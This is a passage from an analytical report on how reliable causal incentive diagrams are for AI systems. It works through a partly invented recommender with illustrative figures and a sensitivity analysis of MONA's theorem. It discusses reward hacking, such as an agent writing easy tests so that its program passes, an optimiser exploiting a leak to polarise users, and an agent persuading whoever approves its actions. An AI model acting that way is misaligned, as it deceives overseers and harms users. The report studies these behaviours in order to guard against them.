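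The method needs variables with a limited number of values, and the number of types grows quickly. If Y has c possible values and its parents have d combinations of values, there are c^d types. A click model with ten score levels and eight combinations of inputs would have 100 million types.

One of Duarte's re-analyses concerns a study by Coppock and Green of whether voting is habit-forming. The study used an experiment in which randomly chosen people received messages urging them to vote in a 2006 primary election. The strongest message warned that their neighbours would find out whether they had voted. The study's causal diagram has an arrow from the message to voting in the primary and another from voting in the primary to voting in a later election, but none directly from the message to the later vote. If the message had no direct effect on the later vote, then among people it persuaded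 to vote in the primary, voting in the primary raised the chance of voting later by 12.8 percentage points.

But some people might have remembered the message and voted in the later election because of it. When Duarte draws the missing arrow and raises θ, the lower bound on the habit effect reaches zero at θ = 0.0106, so the data would be consistent with no habit at all if the message directly affected about 1% of voters. With sampling error taken into account, the finding of a habit effect is robust only up to 0.75%.

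The value is so low because the message had only a small overall effect on turnout in the later election. A habit effect of 12.8 points among the roughly 8% of people whom the message persuaded (a share calculated here from Duarte's figures) raises later turnout by about 1.06 points overall. A direct effect of the message on 1.06% of voters could account for that entire increase. This weakness is not apparent from the original estimate, since 12.8 points looks like a large effect.

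### A recommender with a partly active arrow

The same idea works for arrow b. The numbers and calculations that follow are made up. Suppose the recommender chooses between a neutral post, which doesn't change users' opinions, and a polarising post, which shifts them. Each time the system scores a post, b is active with probability θ. When b is active, the click model uses the user's current opinions.

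| Post shown | User's opinions | Score if b is inactive | Score if b is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | unshifted | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neutral | shifted | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Polarising | shifted | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The middle row can't occur with these two posts, because a user who sees the neutral post keeps their original opinions. The definition of a control incentive still requires that row.

The neutral post earns 0.30 whatever θ is. The polarising post earns

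$$0.25(1-\theta) + 0.45\,\theta = 0.25 + 0.20\,\theta$$

which is more than 0.30 only if θ is above 0.25. Until the leak affects a quarter of scorings, the best decision is still the neutral post.

The control incentive, by contrast, is positive for every θ above zero. It compares the recommender's score with the score it would get if only the user's opinions had responded to a different decision. Below θ = 0.25 the recommender shows the neutral post, so the comparison is with a neutral post shown to a user whose opinions have shifted. That would earn 0.30(1 − θ) + 0.35θ, or 0.30 + 0.05θ. The difference is 0.05θ, which is 0.005 at θ = 0.1.

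The two thresholds differ because the recommender can shift opinions only by showing the polarising post, which starts 0.05 behind the neutral post. The leak has to make up that difference before the recommender changes its choice. The definition keeps the neutral post in place and changes only the opinions, so under the definition the leak doesn't have to make up the 0.05.

In Duarte's terms, the verdict that the diagram contains no control incentive on opinions has a robustness value of zero, because any influence through a missing arrow, however weak, would make it false. Sensitivity analysis therefore can't show that a "no incentive" verdict holds despite a weak missing arrow, but it can support the claim that the incentive is too weak to change the decision. Designers who mainly want to avoid polarising their users may care more about that claim, but they shouldn't report it as an absence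 of incentive.

The threshold of 0.25 also holds only if the recommender cannot detect when b is active. If it could identify the users affected by the leak, it would show them polarising posts and get 0.45 from each instead of 0.30, however few there were. The example rules this out because the recommender observes nothing before it chooses. A recommender with access to user profiles might well learn to identify the affected users.

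### How an optimiser lowers the threshold

Cornfield's argument works partly because a gene's effects aren't optimised to mislead epidemiologists. An optimiser, however, searches for whatever raises its score, which can include exploiting a leak. Suppose the catalogue also contains a post that scores 0.20 when b is inactive and 0.90 when it is active. Its expected score is 0.20 + 0.70θ, which overtakes the neutral post's at θ = 1/7, or about 0.14. An analyst who tested only the two original posts would have reported a threshold of 0.25.

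The new post looks like the worst of the three when b is inactive. Someone choosing posts for a safety test by their normal scores would probably leave it out.

For a post that scores s₀ when b is inactive and s₁ when it is active, the threshold is

$$\theta^* = \frac{0.30 - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

The recommender stops choosing the neutral post at the lowest threshold of any post in the catalogue, so adding posts can lower that threshold but never raise it.

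| Post that shifts opinions | Score if b is inactive | Score if b is active | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original polarising post | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| The post with the large gain | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| A post almost as good as the neutral one | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.016 |
| A post exactly as good as the neutral one | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 |

The post in the last row has the same scores as a neutral post shown to a user with shifted opinions, which is the hypothetical combination used to define a control incentive. If the catalogue contained such a post, the recommender would choose it at any θ above zero and gain 0.05θ, which is the size of the incentive. A control incentive that doesn't affect behaviour today can therefore start to affect it when someone adds an option, and a recommender with millions of posts may already have that option.

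An analyst can get a threshold that holds up against this search by assuming the worst about the active scores. Suppose that every post that shifts opinions scores at least 0.05 less than the neutral post when b is inactive, and that no score can exceed 1. Then no such post can earn more than

$$0.25(1-\theta) + 1 \times \theta = 0.25 + 0.75\,\theta$$

and the neutral post remains the best choice as long as θ is below 1/15, or about 0.067. This is similar in spirit to Duarte's bounds, because it limits how often the arrow is active and leaves open what happens when it is. The price is a much lower threshold than 0.25.

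The calculation relies on the gap of 0.05. Designers can check part of it before deployment by running the frozen click model on every post, since the scores with b inactive don't depend on the leak, but they also have to know which posts shift opinions. In a large catalogue, some of those posts will probably score very close to the best neutral post. If the smallest gap is 0.001, the threshold falls to about 0.0014.

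The optimiser can also influence θ. Suppose the leak runs through an hourly update of session length, so that b is active more often for long videos than for short posts. An audit of typical posts might find b active 2% of the time, while for long videos it is active 30% of the time. The recommender can then raise θ by favouring long videos. To be safe, an analyst should use the highest θ for any kind of post, because the average across posts can be badly misleading.

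Another problem with the transfer is that θ counts separate cases. Duarte adopts the usual assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. This assumption is reasonable for b, where a user's opinions affect that user's scores, but it fails for the route through the log (arrows a1 and a2), because users share the log. If 1% of users change their behaviour and the click model retrains on the log, all users' scores may change. An analyst could instead treat each complete run of the recommender as one case. θ would then be the share of runs in which the route was active, but most designers will have very few runs to learn from.

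### Working without deployment data

Duarte's bound for the voting study depends heavily on its 221,642 observations. Another of the re-analyses shows how much data can narrow a bound. It estimates how an undergraduate degree, compared with A-levels (the exams British students take before university), affected the chance of voting to leave the European Union. Logically, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Survey data narrow this to between −0.568 and 0.432, even with no limit on hidden common causes. When Duarte limits confounding to less than about 6.5% of the population, the effect is clearly negative.

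A designer analysing a recommender before deployment has no such record. The active scores in the example, 0.35 and 0.45, would be guesses, and a threshold calculated from them would be no more reliable. The designer therefore has to use the range of possible scores, as in the calculation that gave 0.067.

The calculation is still worth doing early. Furia and Torkar (2025), in *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering*, recommend examining possible biases before running a study, when the results can still improve its design. A recommender's designers can likewise use the threshold of 0.067 to work out how precisely they have to measure the leak.

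They can also learn some things without any users. If they have the click model, they can feed it altered opinions and see how the scores change, instead of relying on guesses about active scores. To measure θ, they can trace a random sample of scorings and check whether current opinions reached the model. If they trace 50 scorings of one kind of post and find no leak, they can be 95% confident that θ for that kind of post is below about 6%, which is just under the threshold. If the smallest gap between posts is 0.001, they would need to trace about 2,100 scorings and find no leak. Finding out which posts shift opinions is harder because it requires experiments on people.

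A report on the running example could then state:

A neutral post remains the recommender's best choice if users' current opinions reach the click model in no more than 6% of the scorings of each kind of post. This assumes that nothing in the log reaches the click model (a2 is absent), that the recommender cannot tell when opinions reach it, and that when they do not, every post that shifts opinions scores at least 0.05 less than the best neutral post. Even within the 6% limit, the recommender may have a control incentive on users' opinions if they ever reach the click model.

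### Putting a prior on the violation

A threshold shows how strong a missing influence would have to be to matter, but not how likely it is to be that strong. Bayesian sensitivity analysis addresses this by putting a *prior* on the size of the violation, which is a probability distribution representing what the analyst believes about that size before seeing the data. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) is a practical guide to this method. The analyst adds parameters to the model that represent departures from an assumption. The assumption holds exactly when these parameters equal their "null values", usually zero.

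The most common approach is to calculate the result at each point on a grid of parameter values. Oganisian illustrates it with made-up data on 300 patients, in which one treatment appears to lower the rate of remission by 31 percentage points (95% interval: 23 to 39). Sicker patients, those with a higher "toxicity level" that nobody recorded, may have been more likely to get that treatment. The interval first includes zero when a one-standard-deviation difference in toxicity multiplies the odds of either treatment or remission by about 2.7 and the odds of the other by about 0.36. Oganisian considers effects of that size fairly typical and concludes that the result is fragile. The guide also recommends showing the whole grid, since readers may disagree about which values are plausible.

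An analyst who is willing to say more can spread the prior over many values. The following illustration for arrow b is new here. Suppose the analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the designers are right and θ is exactly zero. The other 20% is spread evenly over values of θ from 0 to 0.5. Then:

- the probability of a control incentive on opinions is 20%
- the probability that the original polarising post beats the neutral one is 10%
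- with the 0.90 post in the catalogue, the probability that the recommender abandons the neutral post is about 14%

The average value of θ under this prior is only 0.05. An analyst who put that average into the earlier formulas would find the neutral post well ahead in both catalogues and would miss the 10% or 14% chance of polarisation, which comes from the possibility that the leak is large.

It is easy to confuse θ, which is how often the leak occurs, with the prior, which describes the analyst's uncertainty about the system. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that b is always active and a 90% chance that it is never active. It would be a mistake to set θ to 0.1 and conclude that the neutral post is safe because 0.1 is below 0.25. θ is either 0 or 1 here, and there is a 10% chance that it is 1, in which case the recommender shows polarising posts to everyone.

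The method's main weakness is that the data often can't correct the prior. Oganisian describes the parameter linking an unrecorded factor to the outcome as "non-identifiable", because nobody observes the factor. θ is also non-identifiable until someone measures the leak. Two analysts who start with different priors will reach different conclusions, so a report should state the prior and explain why the analyst chose it.

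The prior also has to give some probability to θ being exactly zero. If an analyst spreads all the probability over positive values, even very small ones, the calculated probability of a control incentive is 1. The prior on the arrow's strength matters less for a "no incentive" verdict than the probability that the arrow exists.

### Probabilities that doubtful arrows exist

An analyst can assign that probability to each doubtful arrow and work out how likely the verdict is to fail. For influenced opinions, the verdict fails if b is present or if a1 and a2 are both present (the overturning sets found earlier). Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for a1, 0.2 for a2 and 0.1 for b, and suppose that the arrows are independent. Then a1 and a2 are both present with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the verdict fails with probability

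$$1 - (1-0.1)(1-0.06) = 0.154$$

If the inputs are right, the probability that the corrected diagram admits the incentive is 0.154. The system might not have the incentive even if the diagram admits it, so the probability of an actual incentive is at most 0.154.

The assumption of independence is often wrong, because a single mistake can leave several arrows out of the diagram. Suppose the designers believe that someone switched off a scheduled job that copied all users' recent behaviour into the log and then retrained the click model on it. If they are mistaken, a1 and a2 are both present. In the extreme case where a2 is never present without a1, the two occur together with probability 0.2 instead of 0.06. The verdict then fails with probability 0.28, nearly twice the original figure.

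Shared causes can also lower the probability that a verdict fails. The verdict on the log fails if a2 is present along with a1 or c, the arrow from the posts to the log. Suppose c also has probability 0.3. If the three arrows are independent, the verdict fails with probability 0.102. But the designers gave the same reason for leaving out a1 and c. If those two arrows are always present or absent together, the probability falls to 0.06. An analyst therefore can't treat independence as the cautious assumption or correct for it with a standard adjustment.

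Duarte faces the same problem when relaxing two assumptions at once. If one fails for a share θ₁ of the population and the other for a share θ₂, the share for which both fail can be anything from max(0, θ₁ + θ₂ − 1) to the smaller of θ₁ and θ₂. If the failures were independent, that share would be θ₁θ₂, but Duarte warns that assuming independence can rule out possibilities that the analysis ought to allow. For the probabilities for a1 and a2, the possible range is 0 to 0.2.

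A verdict can fail only if at least one absence on a sufficient list is wrong. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities on the list, a bound also worked out here, which holds even if the arrows are not independent. For influenced opinions, b and a2 form a sufficient list, so the verdict fails with probability at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. It also fails whenever b is present, so the probability is at least 0.1. Unless the analyst has grounds for treating the arrows as independent, it is more honest to report the range from 0.1 to 0.3 than the single figure 0.154. To find the list with the smallest sum in a larger diagram, the analyst can run the minimum-cut calculation with each arrow's probability as its weight.

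When the analyst knows what the arrows have in common, modeling that directly is better. For the scheduled job, this means estimating the probability that the job is still running, and the probability of each arrow if it is and if it isn't. For a large diagram, a computer can sample many diagrams from these probabilities, run the path test on each, and count how often the verdict fails.

The agent's ability can also be a common cause. Some arrows are absent only because a barrier blocks them, and an agent that can get past one barrier is more likely to get past the others. Probabilities based on experience with a weaker system may then be too low for several arrows at once.

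Each probability must also cover effects of any size. An engineer who puts the probability of b at 10% may be thinking of a leak large enough to notice, but the verdict fails if there is any leak at all. The gap between the probability of a noticeable effect and the probability of any effect is widest for a1, because users talk to each other, so that arrow almost certainly exists on a large platform. Setting its probability to 1 and keeping the arrows independent raises the probability of failure for influenced opinions from 0.154 to 0.28. Before asking an engineer for a probability, the analyst should therefore explain that even the smallest effect counts, and ask separately how large the effect might be.

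## What is lost when every doubtful arrow is drawn

If even the smallest effect counts as an arrow, an analyst can rule out few arrows beyond doubt. An analyst who draws every doubtful arrow may therefore end up drawing nearly every arrow that time order permits. The analyst will then reach no false "no incentive" conclusions about control, but only because the diagram supports hardly any such conclusions.

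### The saturated diagram

The limiting case is a saturated diagram, which contains every arrow that time order permits. Let X be any variable that comes after the decision D and before a utility node U. The diagram then contains both D→X and X→U, which form a directed path from D to U through X, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on X.

The argument uses only X's date, so it covers every variable between the decision D and the utility. The only exceptions are variables before D, which D cannot affect, and those after the last utility node, which cannot affect utility. An analyst could have reached the same verdicts from a dated list of variables, without drawing any arrows.

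A saturated diagram cannot rule out the other incentives either, by an argument also worked out here. In such a diagram, every variable before the decision has arrows into both D and U. The arrow into U makes the variable requisite, so the diagram admits value of information, a response incentive and value of control for it. The diagram also admits value of control for every variable between D and U.

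A diagram can reach this state well before it is saturated. With all its doubtful arrows drawn, the recommender diagram has ten of 15 possible arrows, but it gives the same control verdicts as the saturated diagram, including "admits" for influenced opinions (O), the log (L) and the click model (C). The analyst settled five absences by checking the scoring code and the rest of the design, but once the doubtful arrows are drawn, none of those absences changes a control verdict. Drawing only a1 (O→L) and a2 (L→C) would have produced the same verdicts.

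### Why epidemiologists can better afford the default

A saturated diagram, which has no missing arrows, still gives an epidemiologist a method for estimating an effect. Tennant and colleagues point out that the researcher adjusts for every variable that precedes the exposure. In the study of heavy drinking and early death, the researchers adjust for poverty and childhood illness, which come before the drinking. Liver disease comes afterwards and may be one of the ways drinking kills, so they do not adjust for it when estimating the total effect.

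This works only if the researchers have measured all those earlier variables. If nobody recorded childhood illness, the saturated diagram shows a confounder they cannot fully adjust for. They can still report an estimate, along with how strong the confounding would have to be to overturn it.

Epidemiologists use a causal diagram to decide how to analyse their data, then get their answer from the data. An incentive analyst often has no data yet, so the diagram's verdicts are the whole result. The analyst wants to know which variables the agent could gain by influencing, but a saturated incentive diagram gives the same verdict for every variable between the decision and the utility. It therefore gives designers no reason to change one part of the system before another.

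### How quickly the verdicts go

A simple random model gives a rough idea of how many arrows it takes to lose most of the "no incentive" verdicts. The calculations are new to this report. In the model, ten variables lie in time order between D and U, making 12 nodes and 66 possible arrows. Each possible arrow is drawn independently with probability p.

Work forwards from D, and let r be the number of nodes already reached, counting D itself. The next variable is reached unless the arrows from all r of those nodes are missing, so the probability of reaching it is

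$$1-(1-p)^r$$

Since r is random, the analyst has to average over its possible values. Take p = 0.46, the median saturation in the health diagrams that Tennant and colleagues reviewed. The first variable is reached with probability 0.46. For the second, r is 2 if the first was reached and 1 if it wasn't, which gives

$$0.46 \times 0.7084 + 0.54 \times 0.46 \approx 0.57$$

By the fifth variable, the probability is 0.84.

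For the diagram to admit a control incentive, the variable must also lead to U. The fifth variable is sixth in line counting back from U, so the same calculation gives a probability of 0.89 that it does. The two probabilities depend on different arrows, so they multiply. The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on the fifth variable with probability 0.84 × 0.89, or about 0.75.

The table repeats this for other values of p. Those below 1 are the minimum, lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the saturations in the review.

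| Probability of each arrow | Probability that the fifth variable admits a control incentive | Average number of the ten that do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.31 | 0.38 | 3.3 |
| 0.46 | 0.75 | 6.3 |
| 0.67 | 0.98 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

If drawing the doubtful arrows takes a diagram from 12% of the possible arrows to 46%, the analyst loses about six of the ten "no incentive" verdicts on average, even though more than half the possible arrows are still missing. The loss is fast because D can reach further variables through each one it already reaches.

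Real diagrams are not random, and where the arrows are can matter far more than how many there are. A single chain from D through all ten variables to U has only 11 arrows, or 17% of the possible total, yet it admits a control incentive on every variable. A diagram with every permitted arrow except the ten from the variables into U has 85% of the possible arrows but admits no control incentive on any of the ten variables. An analyst with limited time should therefore look first for missing arrows whose absence blocks many paths. The arrows into the utility node are often the best place to start, because designers write the code that computes the score.

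### What over-warning costs in other fields

Nobody appears to have studied how AI designers respond to diagrams that rule nothing out. Computer security, software engineering and medicine have used cautious warnings for longer, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

The nearest parallel is information-flow control, a security method that attaches a label such as "secret" to sensitive data and to anything the data might have influenced. When it is unclear whether an output depends on the secret, the safe choice is to label it. This leads to *label creep*, which *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) describes as labels rising until a computation can no longer do anything useful.

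*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) measured label creep in running programs. Creep rose steadily in most programs and peaked at 20% on average. The paper attributes this fairly low figure to policies aimed at known security problems. Stricter monitoring produced more creep and could also cause false alarms, for example when an attacker can influence whether a command runs but not what it contains.

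In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of AI agents under a cautious version of the method, in which any agent exposed to sensitive information was permanently labelled sensitive. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive information or came from an agent already labelled sensitive, since a security policy might block those calls. With five agents and four sensitive calls in a task of 20 calls, routing every message through a central agent raised that share by about five percentage points over an ideal network. Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents lowered the share, but no arrangement eliminated the problem, and they conclude that such systems also need safe ways to remove labels.

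Removing a label corresponds to establishing that an arrow is absent, so the conclusion carries over reasonably well. The findings about network density do not, because denser networks in the simulation had less label creep only because agents could send information directly instead of through others. In an incentive diagram, an extra arrow adds a possible influence, which can only make the control verdicts worse.

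Designers of static analysis tools, which look for bugs in a program without running it, face a similar choice. A tool designed to miss no bugs has to allow for sequences of events that can never happen. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces many false alarms to this. Of the 433 alarms examined from the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, 328 were false. Each alarm took developers 10 to 20 minutes, so the false ones alone would take about 55 to 109 hours.

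Developers also stop trusting a tool that raises too many false alarms. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that Google dropped one tool from its code reviews partly for this reason. Google now allows code-review checks to be wrong or ignored up to 10% of the time, and it switches off any check that exceeds the limit until someone improves it.

Even correct warnings can be unhelpful. In 2009, Google devoted a week to clearing the tool's warnings. Engineers reviewed 3,954 of them and filed bug reports for 44%, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but too minor to be worth fixing. Similarly, an "admits" verdict can be correct but unhelpful, because the incentive may exist but be too weak to change any decision.

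False alarms are only part of the explanation. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes a tool that ran overnight and produced lists of bugs, which its makers assigned to developers, who fixed almost none of them. When the same tool, with the same rate of false alarms, commented on new code during review, developers fixed more than 70%. The warnings now reached people who were already thinking about that code. An analyst of incentives might likewise get more from a doubtful arrow by raising it with the engineer building that part of the system than by listing it in a final report.

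Medical software provides the most direct measurements of how people respond to more warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, whose software showed them about 1.27 million reminders. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

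The study was observational, and the evidence is mixed. Clinicians did not become less responsive to new reminders over time, and an earlier systematic review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Still, the result on repeats suggests an easy way to improve a cautious incentive report. Separate warnings about opinions, the log and the click model may look like three problems, so the report could instead give one warning about arrows b and a2 and list the verdicts that depend on them. Ruling out those two arrows would remove all three concerns.

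### Reporting three verdicts instead of two

In a fully drawn diagram, "admits" covers two very different situations. The arrows that are certain may already complete a path, or the path may exist only if several doubtful arrows turn out to be real. A report can separate these by giving one of three verdicts for each variable:

- ruled out on every drawing
- admitted on every drawing
- dependent on named arrows

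*A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar scheme for causes. Data often fit several causal diagrams equally well. The paper calls X a definite cause of Y if it is a cause in all of those diagrams, a definite non-cause if it is a cause in none, and a possible cause otherwise. Listing all the diagrams can take too long, so the paper develops tests that use only the part of the graph around X and a few checks for statistical independence.

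For control incentives, two runs of the path test are usually enough. Because extra arrows never remove a control incentive, the analyst can test the diagram once with only the certain arrows and once with all the doubtful ones added. If both runs give the same result, so will every diagram in between. If they differ, the result depends on particular arrows, which the analyst has to name. In the recommender example, a control incentive on original opinions is ruled out in every version of the diagram, while the results for the other three variables depend on which doubtful arrows are included.

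The shortcut assumes that all the doubtful arrows could be absent together, which is false in an example from Fang and colleagues. In their small network about lung disease, the data fit either direction of causation between smoking and lung cancer, and likewise between smoking and bronchitis. But the two diseases cannot both be causes of smoking, because that would make smoking a collider and leave a different pattern in the data. Smoking must therefore cause at least one of them. Since both diseases lead to shortness of breath, smoking is a definite cause of it, even though the direction of each arrow between smoking and a disease is uncertain.

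The same thing could happen with the recommender. Suppose an engineer has evidence that users' current opinions reach the click model, but does not know whether they get there directly (b) or through the log (a1 and a2). Either route completes a path to the score, so every drawing that fits this evidence admits an incentive on opinions, although the diagram with only the certain arrows rules it out.

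The drawback of the three-way verdict is that the dependent group may be very large. If almost every absence is in doubt, almost every variable will be in that group, and a full list of the arrow combinations behind each verdict could run to hundreds of entries. The analyst can give a shorter, sufficient list of absences instead. Readers may also take "dependent" to mean that the incentive is about as likely as not, although the category implies no probability.

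### Showing two or three diagrams side by side

Some readers will find it easier to compare a few complete diagrams, as epidemiologists occasionally do. *Combining directed acyclic graphs and the change-in-estimate procedure* includes an alternative diagram without an arrow from a person's sex to the type of assistance, because the researchers were unsure of that relationship. Of the 144 articles with available diagrams that Tennant and colleagues reviewed, 28 had more than one, though some of these may have addressed different questions.

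For the recommender, an analyst might show these three:

| Diagram | Opinions (O) | Log (L) | Click model (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' version, with no doubtful arrows | admits none | admits none | admits none |
| The click model ignores the log: a1, b and c drawn, a2 left out | admits | admits none | admits |
| Every doubtful arrow drawn | admits | admits | admits |

The middle row shows the designers what they would gain by settling a2 alone.

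The choice of diagrams can hide a control incentive. The four lettered arrows can be present or absent in 16 combinations. An analyst could show the designers' version, a version with only a1 and c, and a version with only a2. Together, these diagrams include three of the four doubtful arrows, but they admit no control incentive on any of the three variables. Across all 16 combinations, a control incentive appears on opinions in 10, on the log in 6, and on the click model in 11. These counts are not probabilities, because some combinations are likelier than others. The diagrams shown should always include the one with every doubtful arrow drawn.

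### Redesigning the system to settle an absence

The previous two methods describe the doubt more clearly but do not reduce it. Designers can sometimes reduce it by changing the system so that a doubtful arrow is definitely absent. The most dependable way to do this is to use time order, because it still rules out some arrows when every doubtful one is drawn.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that relies on the order of events. An AI system runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters its rewards. The system tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door to leave. The system cannot affect the outside world until then, and by then it has received all of that episode's rewards. Its effects outside the room therefore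 come after the last utility node, so even a diagram with every arrow that time order permits would admit no control incentive on them.

The design severely limits the system, which can work only through text on a screen, within one episode, and with someone shut in the room if the task needs a human judge. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run. The room must stay sealed throughout the episode, because a leak would let the system affect the outside world before its last reward. Cohen and colleagues also had to restrict how the system models the world, because the physical setup was not enough for their formal argument, and they conclude only that the system will probably become unambitious in the long run.

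The saved copy of the click model, described earlier, lets a recommender use time order with less loss, but the copy goes out of date. If a user develops a real interest in gardening during the session, the recommender gets no credit for serving that interest until the designers save a new copy.

Another option is to change what the system learns to maximise. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call *delicate* state, meaning a part of the world for which it is hard to specify a good reward and easy for deliberate action to do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method scores each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate state developed as it would have under some default action. In symbols, the agent maximises

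$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

where a is the action under evaluation, π is the policy the agent expects to follow later, and Z_ā is the delicate state that the default action ā would have produced. In the earlier panda example, with cat posts as the default, the users' new interest in pandas would no longer count.

The diagram of this new objective has no path from the decision to the delicate state. The agent may have plenty of influence over people's beliefs in the real world, but the objective gives it no reason to use that influence.

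However, the doubt has shifted from the system's causal structure to the model that computes the score. Computing the score requires knowing what the delicate state would have been under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify these quantities, except for effects over a single time step. If the model is wrong about how beliefs affect clicks, the score can still include some of the effect of changed beliefs.

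The agent may also change the delicate state by accident, so Farquhar and colleagues need that state to be *stable*, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They hypothesise that political beliefs are fairly stable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

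A language model could usefully suggest which doubtful arrows to investigate first, but labeling an arrow implausible would not establish that it is absent, whether the label came from a model or an engineer. Du and colleagues found that combining language models with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms at Tencent while keeping most of the real bugs, for about 12 cents or less per alarm. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) warns that coding agents used to filter security alarms may also suppress real vulnerabilities.

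### When an uninformative verdict is worth accepting

Sometimes the analyst cannot determine whether the important missing arrows are truly absent, and nobody can redesign the system. The analyst must then choose between a "no incentive" verdict that might be wrong and a verdict that rules nothing out.

Which is better depends on the costs. Let H be the harm from a false "no incentive" verdict, W the cost of withholding the verdict, and q the probability that the incentive exists. Issuing the verdict has an expected cost of qH, so the analyst should withhold it whenever

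$$q > W/H$$

This comparison is this report's own simplification. W covers delay, extra testing and possibly a useful product that never ships. If the harm is 1,000 times as large as W, the analyst should withhold the "no incentive" verdict unless the probability that the incentive exists is below 0.001.

With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, the chance that the corrected recommender diagram admits an incentive on opinions was at least 0.1. If only one in 50 systems with such a diagram really had the incentive, the probability of an incentive would still be at least 0.002, which is twice the threshold. For a variable such as an overseer's ability to shut the system down, where a mistake could be irreversible, H may be so large that no realistic amount of evidence about a doubtful arrow would be enough.

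Facebook's engineers apply the same reasoning to software bugs. They tolerate more false alarms when a missed bug could compromise security or privacy than when it could only crash an app. They also send security warnings to a specialist on call, who decides whether to comment on the code. An AI company could similarly give its uninformative verdicts to people with the time and authority to investigate them.

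The evidence from clinics and code reviews is a reason not to apply this standard to every variable. If needless warnings make designers less likely to act on important ones, that loss belongs in W, and it grows with every low-stakes variable in the report. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists tiered alerts as one proposed remedy for alert fatigue, although each supporting study covered only one site. In an incentive report, an analyst could require the fully drawn diagram for users' opinions and accept a conditional verdict for the log, where a mistake would do less harm.

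## The three practices applied to a published result

The recommender used so far is partly invented. A published theorem is a harder test because other people may already rely on it. The theorem here concerns MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method meant to stop AI systems from learning one kind of cheating. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used the path test to prove that the method removes certain control incentives. They describe the redesigned recommender of Everitt and colleagues as a special case of MONA, so much of the earlier analysis carries over.

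### The method and its theorem

An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take a single action, while others need at least two steps that achieve little separately. For example, an agent that writes the tests for a program and then the program itself can write tests so easy that almost any program passes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it trains each action on all the reward that follows, so the easy tests get credit for the program's success. MONA trains each action only on its own score. That would leave the agent with no reason to prepare for later steps, so an overseer adds *approval*, an estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The agent learns the policy

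$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \right)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

The theorem concerns one action, a_i. In the diagram, this action affects the state s_i, which affects the next state, and so on to the final state s_T. Each state affects the reward for its own step. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that:

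- an ordinary reinforcement learner has an instrumental control incentive on every state and reward from step i onwards
- a MONA agent has one on s_i and on the immediate reward and approval for a_i, but not on any later state or reward

For ordinary training, the proof follows the path from a_i through the states to any later reward. Under MONA, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes for a_i, and no path leads from them to one. (Strictly, the positive half of the theorem shows only that the diagrams admit these incentives.)

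Even when the theorem holds, the agent can still gain by manipulating whoever approves its current action, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. It could, for instance, persuade a human rater that the action will turn out well.

### The arrows that carry the theorem

To show the missing arrows, this report redraws the published diagram with six nodes and sorts its arrows.

- D: the action
- S: the state it leads to
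- F: everything after that, including later rewards
- P: the approver, a person or a model, at the moment of scoring
- A: the approval for the action
- U: whatever training reinforces the action for

The certain arrows are D→S, S→F, S→A, P→A, A→U and S→U, where S→U stands for the immediate reward. Since the action certainly affects the future, the theorem depends on there being no path from the future to U, but three missing arrows could create one.

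| Missing arrow | What it would mean | Reason for omitting it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| e: F→A | the approver sees what happened before scoring the action | designers are told not to use observed outcomes | doubtful |
| f: F→P | later results change the approver before it gives its final score | none given | doubtful |
| g: F→U | training favours the action because of later results | each action is trained only on its own score | doubtful |

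The diagram omits e because of a rule about how to build the system. Farquhar and colleagues write that approval "should not depend on direct observations of the consequences of the agent's action". If an approver follows the rule, e is absent, but the rule doesn't show that any particular approver has followed it.

Time order would settle e and f if the approver always gave a final score before the next step began, but the method does not require this. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from slow processes such as prediction markets or whole research projects. In their own policy-gradient software, the agent finishes an episode before the software splits it into single steps and adds any approval that the environment's reward doesn't already contain. The later states therefore already exist when the software adds approval. If a fixed function supplies the approval,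 an analyst can read the code to confirm that it takes no later state as input. A human rater who can see the whole transcript would have to disregard the later states, and a promise to do so isn't enough to settle the absence.

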